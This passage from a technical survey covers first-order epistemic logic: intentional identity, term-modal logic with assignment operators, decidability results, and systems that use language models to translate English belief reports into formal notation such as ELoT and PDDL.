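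Let $W(x)$ mean that $x$ is a witch, $M(x)$ that $x$ blighted the mare and $S(x)$ that $x$ killed the sow. Let $U_n\varphi$ abbreviate $\neg B_n\varphi\wedge\neg B_n\neg\varphi$, meaning that Nob is unsure whether $\varphi$, which is close enough to wondering whether $\varphi$.

The obvious way to connect "a witch" with "she" is to put one quantifier in front of everything:

$$\exists x(W(x)\wedge B_hM(x)\wedge U_nS(x))$$

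This is false if there are no witches. Moving $W$ inside Hob's belief helps a little:

$$\exists x(B_h(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge U_nS(x))$$

Now $x$ need not be a witch, but it must still be a real person whom Hob believes to be a witch. This fits a village where both men suspect the same old woman, but not one where there is only a rumour.

If the quantifier goes inside Hob's belief, the formula no longer requires anyone to exist, but "she" loses its connection:

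$$B_h\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge U_nS(x)$$

The last $x$ is outside the scope of $\exists x$, so it is like a pronoun without anything to refer back to. Extending the scope of Hob's operator to the end of the sentence repairs this:

$$B_h\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x)\wedge U_nS(x))$$

But this reports what Hob believes about Nob. Hob may never have heard of Nob, or he may be wrong about what Nob is wondering.

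The remaining option is to give each man a quantifier of his own. The question is then what Nob's clause should contain. If he merely believes in a witch and is unsure whether a witch killed the sow, the formula is:

$$B_h\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge B_n\exists x\,W(x)\wedge U_n\exists x(W(x)\wedge S(x))$$

This could be true of two men on different continents who are worried about different witches. It lacks any connection between them. One can add the connection by describing Nob's witch as the one who blighted the mare:

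$$B_h\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge B_n\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge U_n\exists x(W(x)\wedge M(x)\wedge S(x))$$

Now Nob must have a belief about Bob's mare, but he may know nothing about the mare. Describing the witch as "the witch Hob is thinking of" has the same problem, since it requires Nob to have beliefs about Hob.

Hob's operator leads to one set of worlds and Nob's to another. The pronoun must pick out the same witch in both sets, but no object at the actual world can link them.

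One group of proposals supplies the missing object. Nathan Salmon has argued that a myth creates something real but abstract, as a novelist creates a character, and Graham Priest lets quantifiers range over objects that do not exist. On either proposal, the formula $\exists x(B_h(W(x)\wedge M(x))\wedge U_nS(x))$ is correct, but $x$ need not be a flesh-and-blood person. Defenders of either proposal must explain when two people's mistakes produce the same object. Salmon's view also implies that Hob takes an abstract object to be a woman who harms horses.

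Another approach lets the variable range over concepts, as Aloni's does. A concept can have a witch as its value at all of Hob's and Nob's worlds and anyone as its value at the actual world, since the formula makes no claim about that person. But without a limit on the concepts, the formula is too easily true. If Hob's and Nob's worlds don't overlap, a concept can pick out Hob's witch at his worlds and an unrelated witch at Nob's, so the problem of the two men on different continents returns. A natural candidate for the limit is a common source for the two beliefs, such as the rumour. Kaplan's idea that a name has a history could be adapted for this, because two names can go back to the same invented story even if they name nobody.

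Walter Edelberg described a further complication in 1986, using an example in which Smith and Jones died by accident. Detectives Arsky and Barsky both believe the men were murdered, but Arsky thinks there were two murderers and Barsky thinks there was one. "Arsky thinks someone murdered Smith, and Barsky thinks he murdered Jones" sounds true. "Barsky thinks someone murdered Jones, and Arsky thinks he murdered Smith" sounds false, since Arsky denies that Jones's murderer killed Smith. A formula with one quantifier in front of two conjuncts means the same whichever conjunct comes first, so it can't distinguish these sentences unless the context also changes between them. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

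### Agents whose names others may not know

Hob and Nob appear in these formulas only as fixed subscripts. In term-modal logic, a subscript can be a variable, a name or a description, and it can denote different agents at different worlds. When $t$ denotes agent $a$ at $w$, $K_t\varphi$ is true at $w$ if $\varphi$ is true at every world that $a$ cannot rule out at $w$. Corsi and Orlandelli point out that von Wright suggested a system with "known to somebody" and "unknown to everybody" in 1951, and that logicians took almost half a century to build one.

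Quantifiers can now bind the subscript. "Everyone knows that someone knows where the key is" becomes:

$$\forall xK_x\exists y\exists z\,K_y\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},z)$$

Let $x$ and $y$ range over Ann and Bob, and $z$ over the boxes. If Bob watched Ann look, the formula is true, because Ann knows that she knows where the key is, and she has found it in both worlds that Bob cannot rule out. If Bob is unsure whether she looked, the formula is false, because he cannot rule out a world where neither of them knows where the key is.

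Even the introspection axioms need care when a subscript can denote different agents at different worlds. In an example from Kooi's *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic* (2008), the worst student in the class knows that Scott wrote *Waverley* but doesn't know that he is the worst student. He may not know that the worst student knows that Scott wrote *Waverley*, because he may be unable to rule out a world where the worst student is somebody else who has never heard of Scott. So $K_t\varphi\rightarrow K_tK_t\varphi$ can fail when $t$ is a description, even though every student has perfect introspection. The version with a variable, $\forall x(K_x\varphi\rightarrow K_xK_x\varphi)$, is still valid, because $x$ denotes the same student at every world.

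Names cause the same ambiguity in nested reports. In an example from the computer scientist Adam Grove, a robot has broken down and sent out a call for help, and another robot is responsible for repairs. The broken robot can wait quietly if it knows that the repair robot knows that it needs help, and otherwise it should try something else. In *When Names Are Not Commonly Known*, Wang and Seligman distinguish four answers to what exactly the broken robot must know, using one new operator, the assignment operator $[x:=t]$.

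The operator finds the agent whom $t$ denotes at the current world and stores that agent as the value of $x$. Whatever follows then uses $x$, which keeps its value when the evaluation moves to other worlds:

$$M,w,\sigma\models[x:=t]\varphi\quad\text{iff}\quad M,w,\sigma[x\mapsto\sigma_w(t)]\models\varphi$$

Here $\sigma$ lists the current values of the variables, $\sigma_w(t)$ is the agent whom $t$ denotes at $w$, and $\sigma[x\mapsto\ldots]$ is the list with the value of $x$ changed. Let $c$ be the name of the broken robot, $m$ the name of the repair robot and $H$ "needs help":

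| Formula | What the broken robot knows |
|---|---|
| $K_cK_mH(c)$ | whichever robot is named $m$ knows that whichever robot is named $c$ needs help |
| $[x:=c]K_cK_mH(x)$ | whichever robot is named $m$ knows that this very robot needs help |
| $[y:=m]K_cK_yH(c)$ | the actual repair robot knows that whichever robot is named $c$ needs help |
| $[x:=c][y:=m]K_cK_yH(x)$ | the actual repair robot knows that this very robot needs help |

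Only the bottom formula is enough for the broken robot to stop worrying. $K_cK_mH(c)$ is not enough because the repair robot may have heard the name $c$ without knowing which machine it belongs to, and the broken robot may not know that $m$ names the repair robot.

The same operator expresses a kind of knowing who. The formula $[x:=t]K_a(x=t)$ is true if, at every world Ann cannot rule out, $t$ names the person it actually names. The operator also distinguishes a witness to a murder, who could pick the killer out of a line-up but doesn't know his name, from someone who read the killer's and victim's names in the newspaper but would recognise neither person. With $k$ for the killer's name and $d$ for the victim's, the witness satisfies $[x:=k][y:=d]K\,\mathit{Killed}(x,y)$ and the newspaper reader satisfies $K\,\mathit{Killed}(k,d)$.

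An agent may also be unsure whether another agent is alive. In a computer network, one process may not know whether another has crashed, and it is unclear what a crashed process knows. Some logicians have treated it as knowing everything, including contradictions, and others have given formulas about its knowledge no truth value. Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, avoids the question by allowing names only inside assignment operators. $[x:=b]\varphi$ means "if $b$ is alive, then $\varphi$ holds of $b$", and $\langle x:=b\rangle\varphi$ means "$b$ is alive, and $\varphi$ holds of $b$". A nested formula must use one of these operators for each process it names, so it cannot be about what a crashed process knows.

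### What it costs to decide whether a formula is valid

For propositional epistemic logic, where atomic sentences are single letters, a program can always determine whether a formula is valid, because any formula that is true somewhere is true in some small model. For one agent with S5 knowledge, the model needs no more worlds than the formula has symbols, so the program can search all models up to that size for one where the formula is false. With two or more agents the problem is harder. Halpern and Moses showed in 1992 that it is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the formula's length, but known methods can take exponentially long.

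Quantifiers change this completely. First-order logic is undecidable even without $K$, which means that no program can correctly classify every formula as valid or not. It has decidable fragments, such as the one that uses only one-place predicates like $\mathit{Looked}(x)$. Kripke proved in 1962 that adding a single modal operator makes even that fragment undecidable. The trick is to imitate a two-place predicate $R(x,y)$ with

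$$\neg K_a\neg(P(x)\wedge Q(y))$$

meaning that Ann considers it possible that $x$ is $P$ and $y$ is $Q$. Since each pair of objects can have its own world, this formula can be true of any pairs one likes. One-place predicates and $K$ together can therefore express everything that a two-place predicate can, and first-order logic with a two-place predicate is undecidable.

Term-modal logic is undecidable even when its atomic sentences are propositional letters. Kooi's richer system can also repeat operators any number of times, and no proof system can derive all of its valid formulas.

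To restore decidability, logicians have studied restrictions such as the monodic fragment, which allows at most one free variable inside the scope of a modal operator. "Ann knows which box holds the key" is in this fragment, because its formula $\exists xK_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x)$ has only $x$ free inside the scope of $K_a$. "For every key, Ann knows which box it is in" falls outside it, because $K_a\mathit{In}(y,x)$ has two free variables. Most decidable fragments of first-order logic stay decidable when one adds modal operators under this restriction.

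A newer restriction leaves the number of variables alone and requires every quantifier to stand directly next to an operator. The allowed pairs are called bundles, and there are four: $\exists xK$, $\forall xK$, $K\exists x$ and $K\forall x$. Which combinations are decidable depends on the objects at each world. The following results hold when an object that exists at a world also exists at every world linked from it:

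| Bundles in the language | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| $\exists xK$ and $\forall xK$ | yes |
| $\forall xK$, $K\forall x$ and $K\exists x$ | yes |
| $\exists xK$ and $K\exists x$ | yes, although some formulas are true only in infinite models |
| $\exists xK$ and $K\forall x$ | no |
| $\exists xK$, $\forall xK$ and $K\exists x$ | no |

The row with $\exists xK$ and $K\exists x$ was the last open case until Joshi and Padmanabha (2025) proved it decidable in *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model Property*. These bundles express knowing which box holds the key and knowing that some box does. The usual argument from small models isn't available because formulas in this fragment can require infinitely many objects. They can describe a world where every object has another above it, nothing is above itself, and whatever is above something is also above everything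 below that thing. Joshi and Padmanabha's procedure builds a finite structure that represents the infinite model. It works because the bundles don't allow three quantifiers in a row at the same world, which undecidability proofs typically need to lay out a grid.

The result does not settle the matter for the knowledge of Ann and Bob, because the fragment has one operator, no names and no identity sign, and its accessibility relation can be anything. In S5 the relation is symmetric, so worlds it connects must have exactly the same objects. When all worlds have the same objects, $\forall xK$ by itself is undecidable, even with only one-place predicates and no conditions on the relation.

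Even finding a complete list of axioms is harder than it looks. Sawasaki (2025), in *Semantic Incompleteness of Liberman et al. (2020)'s Hilbert-style System*, found that a published proof system for term-modal logic cannot derive this valid formula:

$$x=c\rightarrow(P(x)\rightarrow P(c))$$

If $x$ is $c$ and $x$ has the property $P$, then $c$ has it too. This is the substitution principle from the beginning of the section, applied where there is no operator to make it fail. Liberman and colleagues restricted their axiom to variables because substituting names inside $K$ is invalid, but the restriction also excludes harmless cases like this one.

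To show that the formula can't be derived, Sawasaki invented a semantics in which what a name denotes depends on the predicate next to it. For example, "Lewis" might be C. I. Lewis in "Lewis wrote *Symbolic Logic*" and David Lewis in "Lewis wrote *Counterfactuals*". Under this semantics, every axiom of the system is true and every rule preserves truth, but the formula can be false, so the system can't prove it. The same gap appears with a $K$ that has no subscript, so the subscripts don't cause it. Wang and Seligman's quantifier-free system does not have the gap. It includes an axiom that allows substitution of any term in atomic sentences, and they proved that the system is complete for S5 knowledge.

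None of this makes it hard to check a formula in a given finite model, because there is no search through models. The program takes the parts of the formula from the smallest to the largest and records, for each world and each choice of objects for the free variables, whether the part is true there. Take "Bob knows that Ann knows which box holds the key":

$$K_b\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$$

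The model with four worlds has five objects (Ann, Bob, the key and two boxes). Four parts of the formula contain a free $x$: $\mathit{Box}(x)$, $\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x)$, $K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x)$ and the conjunction. Each needs $4\times5=20$ entries. The part that begins with $\exists x$ and the whole formula need four entries each, for a total of 88. To fill in an entry for $K$, the program only has to check the entries for the linked worlds. Each further free variable multiplies the number of entries by the number of objects, but everyday reports seldom need more than two or three. The number of worlds is more likely to be the problem, because it can double with every independent fact.

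## Translating English reports into first-order epistemic formulas

A program can easily check a formula in a finite model, but somebody has to write the formula first. Someone standing by the boxes would say "Bob knows Ann knows which box it's in", and anyone who wants to use the logic has to translate that sentence into $K_b\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$.

First-order epistemic formulas suit this translation because almost any English sentence can follow "believes that", including one with "some", "or" or "not", and "knows" can also introduce a "which" clause. First-order logic has a symbol or a fixed pattern for each of these words. If the parts of the formula fit together as the parts of the sentence do, the truth clauses for "some", "or" and $B_a$ determine when the whole formula is true, so nobody has to work out the truth conditions of each new sentence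 separately.

### Four alternatives

Take "Ann believes there is a red key in box 1 or box 3". Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or holding one red or blue key.

| Representation | What the sentence becomes |
|---|---|
| First-order epistemic formula | $B_a\exists x(\mathit{Key}(x)\wedge\mathit{Red}(x)\wedge(\mathit{In}(x,\mathit{box}_1)\vee\mathit{In}(x,\mathit{box}_3)))$ |
| Unanalysed proposition | $B_a q$ |
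| Bare set of worlds | a list of 15 of the 27 possible arrangements of keys |
| Comparison of probabilities | Ann gives at least a certain probability to there being a red key in box 1 or box 3 |
| No formula | the English sentence itself, which a person or a language model judges |

The letter $q$ doesn't show what follows from the embedded sentence. If we instead use a separate letter for each colour in each box, the formula depends on the number of boxes. These problems hardly matter in stories about the location of a single object, so Wu and colleagues could use atomic sentences such as "the chocolate is in the drawer".

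A set of worlds cannot replace the embedded formula as a translation, because it is the result of evaluating that formula. The list of 15 arrangements does not show how "red", "or" and "box 3" contributed to it. Earlier psychological models of how people infer beliefs had no language for beliefs. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) moved to formulas because a formula can express one aspect of what somebody believes, as a speaker's report does.

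Comparisons of probabilities lose nothing in meaning. The problem is that they are harder to write, as the parsing test described below found.

Belief questions can also be answered without belief formulas. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate each story into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a first-order language for describing situations and actions to planning programs. A program carried out the actions and recorded the state after each one. The language model then read this record and answered, in ordinary words, a question about someone's beliefs or goals. On 600 questions about people in household scenes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 69.4% to 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for people.

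So good answers do not require a belief formula. But when Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors on two benchmarks, the record was correct in 27 and the reasoning from it was wrong. A program could check the record, but without a formula it could not check the reasoning. The benchmark *OmniToM* (2026) comes a little closer to using formulas. Models must list who believes what and how deeply the beliefs are nested, but the content of each belief stays in English, so there are no rules for what follows from the list.

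### Several correct formulas for one sentence

English does not determine a single formula. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey, give several translations of "Every student passed some exam", including these two:

- $\forall x(\mathit{Student}(x)\rightarrow\exists y(\mathit{Exam}(y)\wedge\mathit{Passed}(x,y)))$
- $\forall x(\mathit{Student}(x)\rightarrow\mathit{PassedSomeExam}(x))$

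Both are correct, but the shorter one has no terms for exams, so it cannot be extended to say which exam a student passed. Which to use depends on what else one needs to express. In the key story, a predicate $\mathit{HasRedKey}$ would be enough for "Ann believes box 1 has a red key in it", but it could not express "Ann knows what colour the key in box 1 is", which requires colours to be objects that "some" can range over.

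This makes translations hard to score, because a program's formula may differ from the reference only in vocabulary. The survey attributes conflicting reports about how well language models translate into logic to such differences between tests. It recommends giving the translator the vocabulary, with the meaning of each symbol, and then checking whether its formula is logically equivalent to the reference. The strongest reasoning models already do well under these conditions.

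Translating belief reports also requires choosing which attitudes the notation will distinguish. It could use a single operator for all of "believes", "knows", "is unsure" and "thinks it might", or a separate operator for each.

### Adding "believes" to a planning language

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, started with a single operator. They wanted to model how people judge statements about a player who walks through a maze looking for keys hidden in boxes. PDDL could already describe the maze, since it has objects, predicates, "not", "and", "or", "exists" and "forall". They added `believes`, which takes an agent and any ordinary PDDL sentence. "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" becomes:

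`(believes player (exists (?k - key) (and (iscolor ?k red) (inside ?k box1))))`

`?k - key` introduces a variable that ranges over keys. In the notation used so far, the formula is $B_{\mathit{player}}\exists x(\mathit{Key}(x)\wedge\mathit{Red}(x)\wedge\mathit{In}(x,\mathit{box}_1))$. A language model wrote such formulas after seeing a few examples. A hand-written grammar could also have done this, but it would have taken a lot of work and covered only a small part of English.

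To keep the model simple, Ying and colleagues assumed that the player knows what is in every box. The player's belief at any moment is therefore a single complete state of the maze, and `believes` is true of a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in that state. The observer doesn't know what the boxes contain and has to infer it from the player's movements.

This assumption removes most of the distinctions the operator is meant to make. In a single state, "the key is in box 1 or box 2" is true only if one half is true, so "the player believes it is in box 1 or box 2" is equivalent to "the player believes it is in box 1, or believes it is in box 2". Believing that some box holds the key is likewise equivalent to believing of a particular box that it holds the key. The assumption also rules out false beliefs, ignorance and "might", as Ying and colleagues themselves noted.

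### An epistemic language of thought

Their next system, described in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), removes the assumption. They call its notation an epistemic language of thought (ELoT), after the philosophical hypothesis that people think in an inner language with its own grammar.

An agent's belief is now a collection of possible states $s_i$, each with a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. These are the possible worlds of a Kripke model, with a number attached to each. The probability that agent $a$ gives to a sentence $\varphi$ is the total weight of the states where it is true:

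$$\Pr(a,\varphi)=\sum_i w_i\cdot[\![\varphi]\!]_{s_i}$$

Here $[\![\varphi]\!]_{s_i}$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in $s_i$ and 0 if it is false. All the epistemic vocabulary is defined in terms of the probability a proposition has for an agent, usually by comparing it with a belief threshold, the minimum probability needed for a word to apply.

| Expression | Definition |
|---|---|
| `believes`$(a,\varphi)$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)\geq 0.75$ |
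| `knows_that`$(a,\varphi)$ | `believes`$(a,\varphi)\wedge\varphi$ |
| `knows_if`$(a,\varphi)$ | `knows_that`$(a,\varphi)\vee$ `knows_that`$(a,\neg\varphi)$ |
| `knows_about`$(a,C,\varphi)$ | $\exists x(C(x)\wedge$ `knows_that`$(a,\varphi(x)))$ |
| `not_knows_that`$(a,\varphi)$ | $\neg$`believes`$(a,\varphi)\wedge\varphi$ |
| `certain_that`$(a,\varphi)$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)\geq 0.95$ |
| `uncertain_if`$(a,\varphi,\psi)$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)<0.70$ and $\Pr(a,\psi)<0.70$ |
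| `uncertain_about`$(a,C,\varphi)$ | $\forall x(C(x)\rightarrow\Pr(a,\varphi(x))<0.70)$ |
| `might`$(\varphi)$, said of $a$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)\geq 0.20$ |
| `must`$(\varphi)$, said of $a$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)\geq 0.95$ |
| `more`$(\mathit{likely},\varphi,\psi)$, said of $a$ | $\Pr(a,\varphi)>\Pr(a,\psi)$ |

"Could" has the same threshold as "might". "May" has 0.30, "likely" 0.70 and "should" 0.80, while "unlikely" applies to low probabilities and has 0.40.

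`knows_about` is Hintikka's "knows which". In "Ann knows which box holds the key", $C$ is "is a box" and $\varphi(x)$ is "the key is in $x$". His formula and the expanded ELoT definition are:

$$\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$$

$$\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge\Pr(a,\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))\geq 0.75\wedge\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$$

In both, "some" takes scope over the attitude. The only change is that a confident true belief replaces $K_a$. Whether people accept such a belief as knowledge is a separate question.

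Quantifiers can appear outside the operators. Ying and colleagues translate "The player knows the color of the keys in all of the boxes" as "for every box, `knows_about` the colour of the key in it". The key's colour can therefore differ from box to box, as the person to trust differs from one young mother to another in Hintikka's example.

`not_knows_that` is stronger than the $\neg K_a\varphi$ of epistemic logic because it requires $\varphi$ to be true. This fits English, since someone who says "Ann doesn't know that there is a blue key in box 2" normally takes for granted that there is one.

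The definition of uncertainty fits less well. "The player is uncertain about what's in box 2" becomes "for every colour, the player gives a probability below 0.70 that box 2 contains a key of that colour". A player who is sure that the box is empty gives every colour probability 0, so she counts as uncertain under this formula. Adding "empty" to the list of possible contents would fix this.

If the threshold for `believes` were 1, the operator would be the $B_a$ of epistemic logic, since a sentence has probability 1 when it is true at every world that has any weight. With a threshold of 0.75, axiom K fails. Suppose there are four boxes and Bob thinks the key is equally likely to be in each. He gives probability 0.75 to the key not being in box 1, so he believes it isn't there, and he believes the same of boxes 2, 3 and 4. He is also certain that the key is in one of them, so no possible world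 makes all his beliefs true. Bob still believes everything that follows from any one of his beliefs, because a consequence is at least as probable as what it follows from.

The threshold values are less precise than they look. Ying and colleagues took starting values from earlier studies of the probabilities people attach to words like "likely", then adjusted them in steps of 0.05 to fit people's ratings of belief reports. This changed only two thresholds, raising "likely" from 0.60 to 0.70 and "uncertain" from 0.50 to 0.70.

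To keep the computation manageable, they also built each possible belief by dealing three equal shares of probability among the states, so no probability can fall between 2/3 and 1. Thresholds of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95 therefore all require a probability of 1, and "likely", "believes", "should" and "must" are equivalent in the fitted model. "Could", "might" and "may" are also equivalent. The problem with the four boxes can't arise either, because believing something always requires all three shares. The ratings support a division into strong and weak words, but not a distinction between thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95.

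### Three sentences, down to the probabilities

Suppose there are three boxes and the key is in box 1. Ann has looked, so all three of her shares are on box 1. Bob has put two shares on box 1 and one on box 2.

**"Bob thinks the key might be in box 2 or box 3."**

1. The innermost sentence is $\varphi=\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_2)\vee\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_3)$.
2. The ELoT formula is `believes`$(\mathit{bob},$ `might`$(\varphi))$.
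3. `might`$(\varphi)$ is a condition that any agent $A$ can meet, $\Pr(A,\varphi)\geq 0.20$. When `believes` stands before such a condition, it only supplies the agent.
4. The result is $\Pr(\mathit{bob},\varphi)\geq 0.20$.

Bob gives $\varphi$ probability 1/3, so the report is true. An English speaker might object that Bob has ruled out box 3, since "might be in box 2 or box 3" usually suggests that each is possible. Linguists call this a free-choice inference, and the ELoT formula doesn't support it.

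**"Ann knows which box holds the key."**

1. The ELoT formula is `knows_about`$(\mathit{ann},\mathit{Box}(x),\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$.
2. By the definition of `knows_about`, this is $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge$ `knows_that`$(\mathit{ann},\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x)))$.
3. Replacing `knows_that` with belief plus truth gives $\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge\Pr(\mathit{ann},\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))\geq 0.75\wedge\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$.

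Box 1 meets all the conditions, so the report is true. The same report about Bob is false, because he gives box 1 a probability of only 2/3 and the other boxes less.

**"Bob believes the key is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2."**

1. The two sentences to compare are $\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_1)$ and $\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_2)$.
2. The ELoT formula is `believes`$(\mathit{bob},$ `more`$(\mathit{likely},\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_1),\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_2)))$.
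3. `believes` again supplies only the agent, which leaves $\Pr(\mathit{bob},\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_1))>\Pr(\mathit{bob},\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},\mathit{box}_2))$.

This is true, because 2/3 is greater than 1/3. "Bob believes the key is in box 1" is false, because 2/3 is below 0.75. A Kripke model without weights could not distinguish these reports, because it represents only which worlds Bob considers possible.

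The threshold 0.75 does not appear in the results for the sentences with "might" and "more likely". If `believes` added its own threshold there, the first result would be $\Pr(\mathit{bob},\Pr(\mathit{bob},\varphi)\geq 0.20)\geq 0.75$, which is about Bob's opinion of his own opinion.

### Getting a language model to write the formulas

Ying and colleagues used LLaMa 3.1 8B, a small language model, as their translator. The prompt contained 36 English sentences with their ELoT formulas. (In one of the printed examples, a blue key in the English has become a red one in the formula, so even the people who designed the notation can slip.)

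The model writes a formula one piece at a time, and a program allows only pieces that can continue a grammatical ELoT formula. This restriction alone could lead the model to a formula it would never have written otherwise, because a promising beginning may have only bad endings. The program therefore uses sequential Monte Carlo. It keeps ten unfinished translations in parallel, weights each by how well it is going, and replaces poor candidates with copies of better ones. When all are complete, it takes the formula with the greatest weight.

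They tested the translation on 125 sentences that people had written about players in the maze, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key". They wrote reference translations by hand, once in ELoT and once as bare comparisons of probabilities, which they call the lowered form. The two notations can express the same things. They counted exact matches with the references and judged by hand which of the remaining translations were reasonable equivalents.

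| Translator | ELoT: exact | ELoT: equivalent | Lowered: exact | Lowered: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 3.1 8B, constrained by the grammar | 81% | 91% | 34% | 42% |
| LLaMa 3.1 8B, unconstrained, majority of ten | 65% | 69% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemini Flash 8B, unconstrained, majority of ten | 69% | 80% | 60% | 68% |

LLaMa's mistranslation of "The player believes that box 3 is empty" shows why the lowered form is harder. It wrote that the player's probability reaches the threshold for "believes" *and* that box 3 is empty. The formula is grammatical, but the second condition turns the belief into knowledge. In ELoT the model only had to choose the word `believes`, which it did correctly.

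Unconstrained models also made less interesting errors, often omitting the label `formula` that ELoT requires around a plain embedded sentence. Gemini omitted it in all ten attempts at one sentence. The grammar prevents such errors, which probably accounts for much of the constrained parser's advantage in ELoT.

The result supports the practical rule that formulas should follow English closely, with roughly one operator for each epistemic verb. A program can expand `knows_that` into belief plus truth without error, just as a compiler turns high-level code into machine code, so there's no reason to make the translator do it. The rule matters more for some translators than others. The gap in equivalent translations was 49 percentage points for the constrained LLaMa and 12 for Gemini, and it may be smaller for today's strongest models.

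Ying and colleagues also connect the result to the idea of a language of thought, but it is weak evidence that people think in ELoT. How easily a language model writes a formula depends on its training text and the examples in its prompt. The ELoT scores also don't depend on the definitions, since the correct formulas would look the same if `knows_that` required certainty or `might` had a threshold of 0.40. Evidence about human thought would have to come from people, for example from which reports they confuse.

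### "Bob thinks Ann thinks" is not in the language

ELoT cannot express nested attributions because `believes`, `knows_that` and the other operators take only base formulas, which describe the maze and contain no belief operators. "Bob thinks Ann knows which box holds the key" therefore has no translation, and a parser constrained to the grammar would have to return a formula with a different meaning.

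The restriction comes from the semantics. $\Pr(\mathit{bob},\varphi)$ adds up the weights of the states where $\varphi$ is true. A state specifies where the keys are but not what Ann believes, so "Ann believes the key is in box 1" is neither true nor false in a state.

Adding Ann's belief to each state makes the number of possible beliefs grow quickly. If the key is in one of three boxes, distributing three equal shares of belief among the three states gives 10 possible beliefs for Ann. Bob's belief must cover both the key and Ann's belief about it, so he has 30 combinations to consider, and distributing three shares among those gives 4,960 possible beliefs. Another layer, for what Ann believes about both the key and Bob's beliefs of this kind, gives more than 500 billion. A Kripke model avoids this growth by including only the worlds that the story needs, such as the four in which Ann did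 or did not look.

In *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2021) built a planner that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal about agents' beliefs. In one of their problems, agents move between two rooms and share secrets with everyone present, and the goal may be to give one agent a false belief about what another believes.

Each of their formulas is an atomic sentence or its negation, preceded by any number of operators up to a fixed depth. Each operator is either "$i$ believes that" or "$i$ considers it possible that", and there are no quantifiers. "Bob believes that Ann believes the key is in box 1" and "Bob believes that the key is not in box 3" are allowed. "Bob believes that the key is in box 1 or box 2" is excluded because it has an "or" inside the belief.

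This keeps the number of formulas small. With Ann, Bob, three boxes and a nesting depth of up to two, there are only 78 after merging repeated operators of the same agent. The planner can treat each formula as a yes-or-no fact and use methods developed for ordinary planning problems. The axioms become side effects of actions. For instance, an action that makes Bob believe something also makes him consider it possible, as axiom D requires.

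In exchange for this speed, the planner can't represent the middle formula from the three-places table, where "some" stands between the two operators. "Bob believes that Ann knows which box" needs either a quantifier or a chain of "or"s inside Bob's belief. Muise and colleagues accept this limit because allowing "or" would make the reasoning take far more computation.

Another planner, presented in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018), allows arbitrary nested formulas, including those with "or", and converts them to a standard form before reasoning with them. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) describes two more, EFP and PG-EFP, which also handle common knowledge and have no limit on nesting depth, as long as the starting model does not have too many worlds.

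### Translating nested reports

All of these planners start from formulas that a person has written. *ToM-LM* (Tang and Belle, 2024) instead uses a language model to translate each problem into input for SMCDEL, a program that checks formulas in dynamic epistemic logic. SMCDEL then computes the answer. The 200 test problems came from *MindGames* (2023), whose problems can involve beliefs about beliefs.

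GPT-3.5 answered 58% of the problems correctly when it worked directly from the English. When it wrote formulas instead, accuracy fell to 49%, because 22% of the formulas would not run and others were wrong. Training it on 150 problems paired with their formulas raised accuracy to 91%, compared with 76% after training on answers alone, so the formulas helped only after the model had learned to write them.

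A program generated the English in *MindGames* from formulas, so the translator only had to recover the formula behind a regular phrasing. People's own sentences are less regular.

*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) handles nested questions without translating each one separately. A program extracts a story's events by matching its sentences against templates, and a small neural network learns who saw which event. The system uses this information to build a belief relation for each person. The training questions all have one layer, such as where Bob thinks the ball is. "Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the box" becomes two belief operators applied in sequence, and the same procedure gives formulas with up to four operators. The atomic sentences are again unanalysed.

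| System | "Or" inside a belief | "Some" and "which" | Belief about belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELoT | yes | yes | no |
| Muise and colleagues | no | no | to a fixed depth |
| Huang and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Tang and Belle | yes | no | yes |

None of the systems in the table can translate "Bob thinks Ann knows which box holds the key" into $B_b\exists x(\mathit{Box}(x)\wedge K_a\mathit{In}(\mathit{key},x))$. A system that allows "or" can list the boxes instead, but this is the kind of expansion that made the lowered form difficult for LLaMa.

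Even finding nested reports in ordinary text is difficult. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) tested language models on detecting beliefs in text, including beliefs that an author attributes to other people. The models did poorly on these nested cases, and the best system relied on a separately trained component to find the events the beliefs were about.

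## Judging a belief report from what a person does

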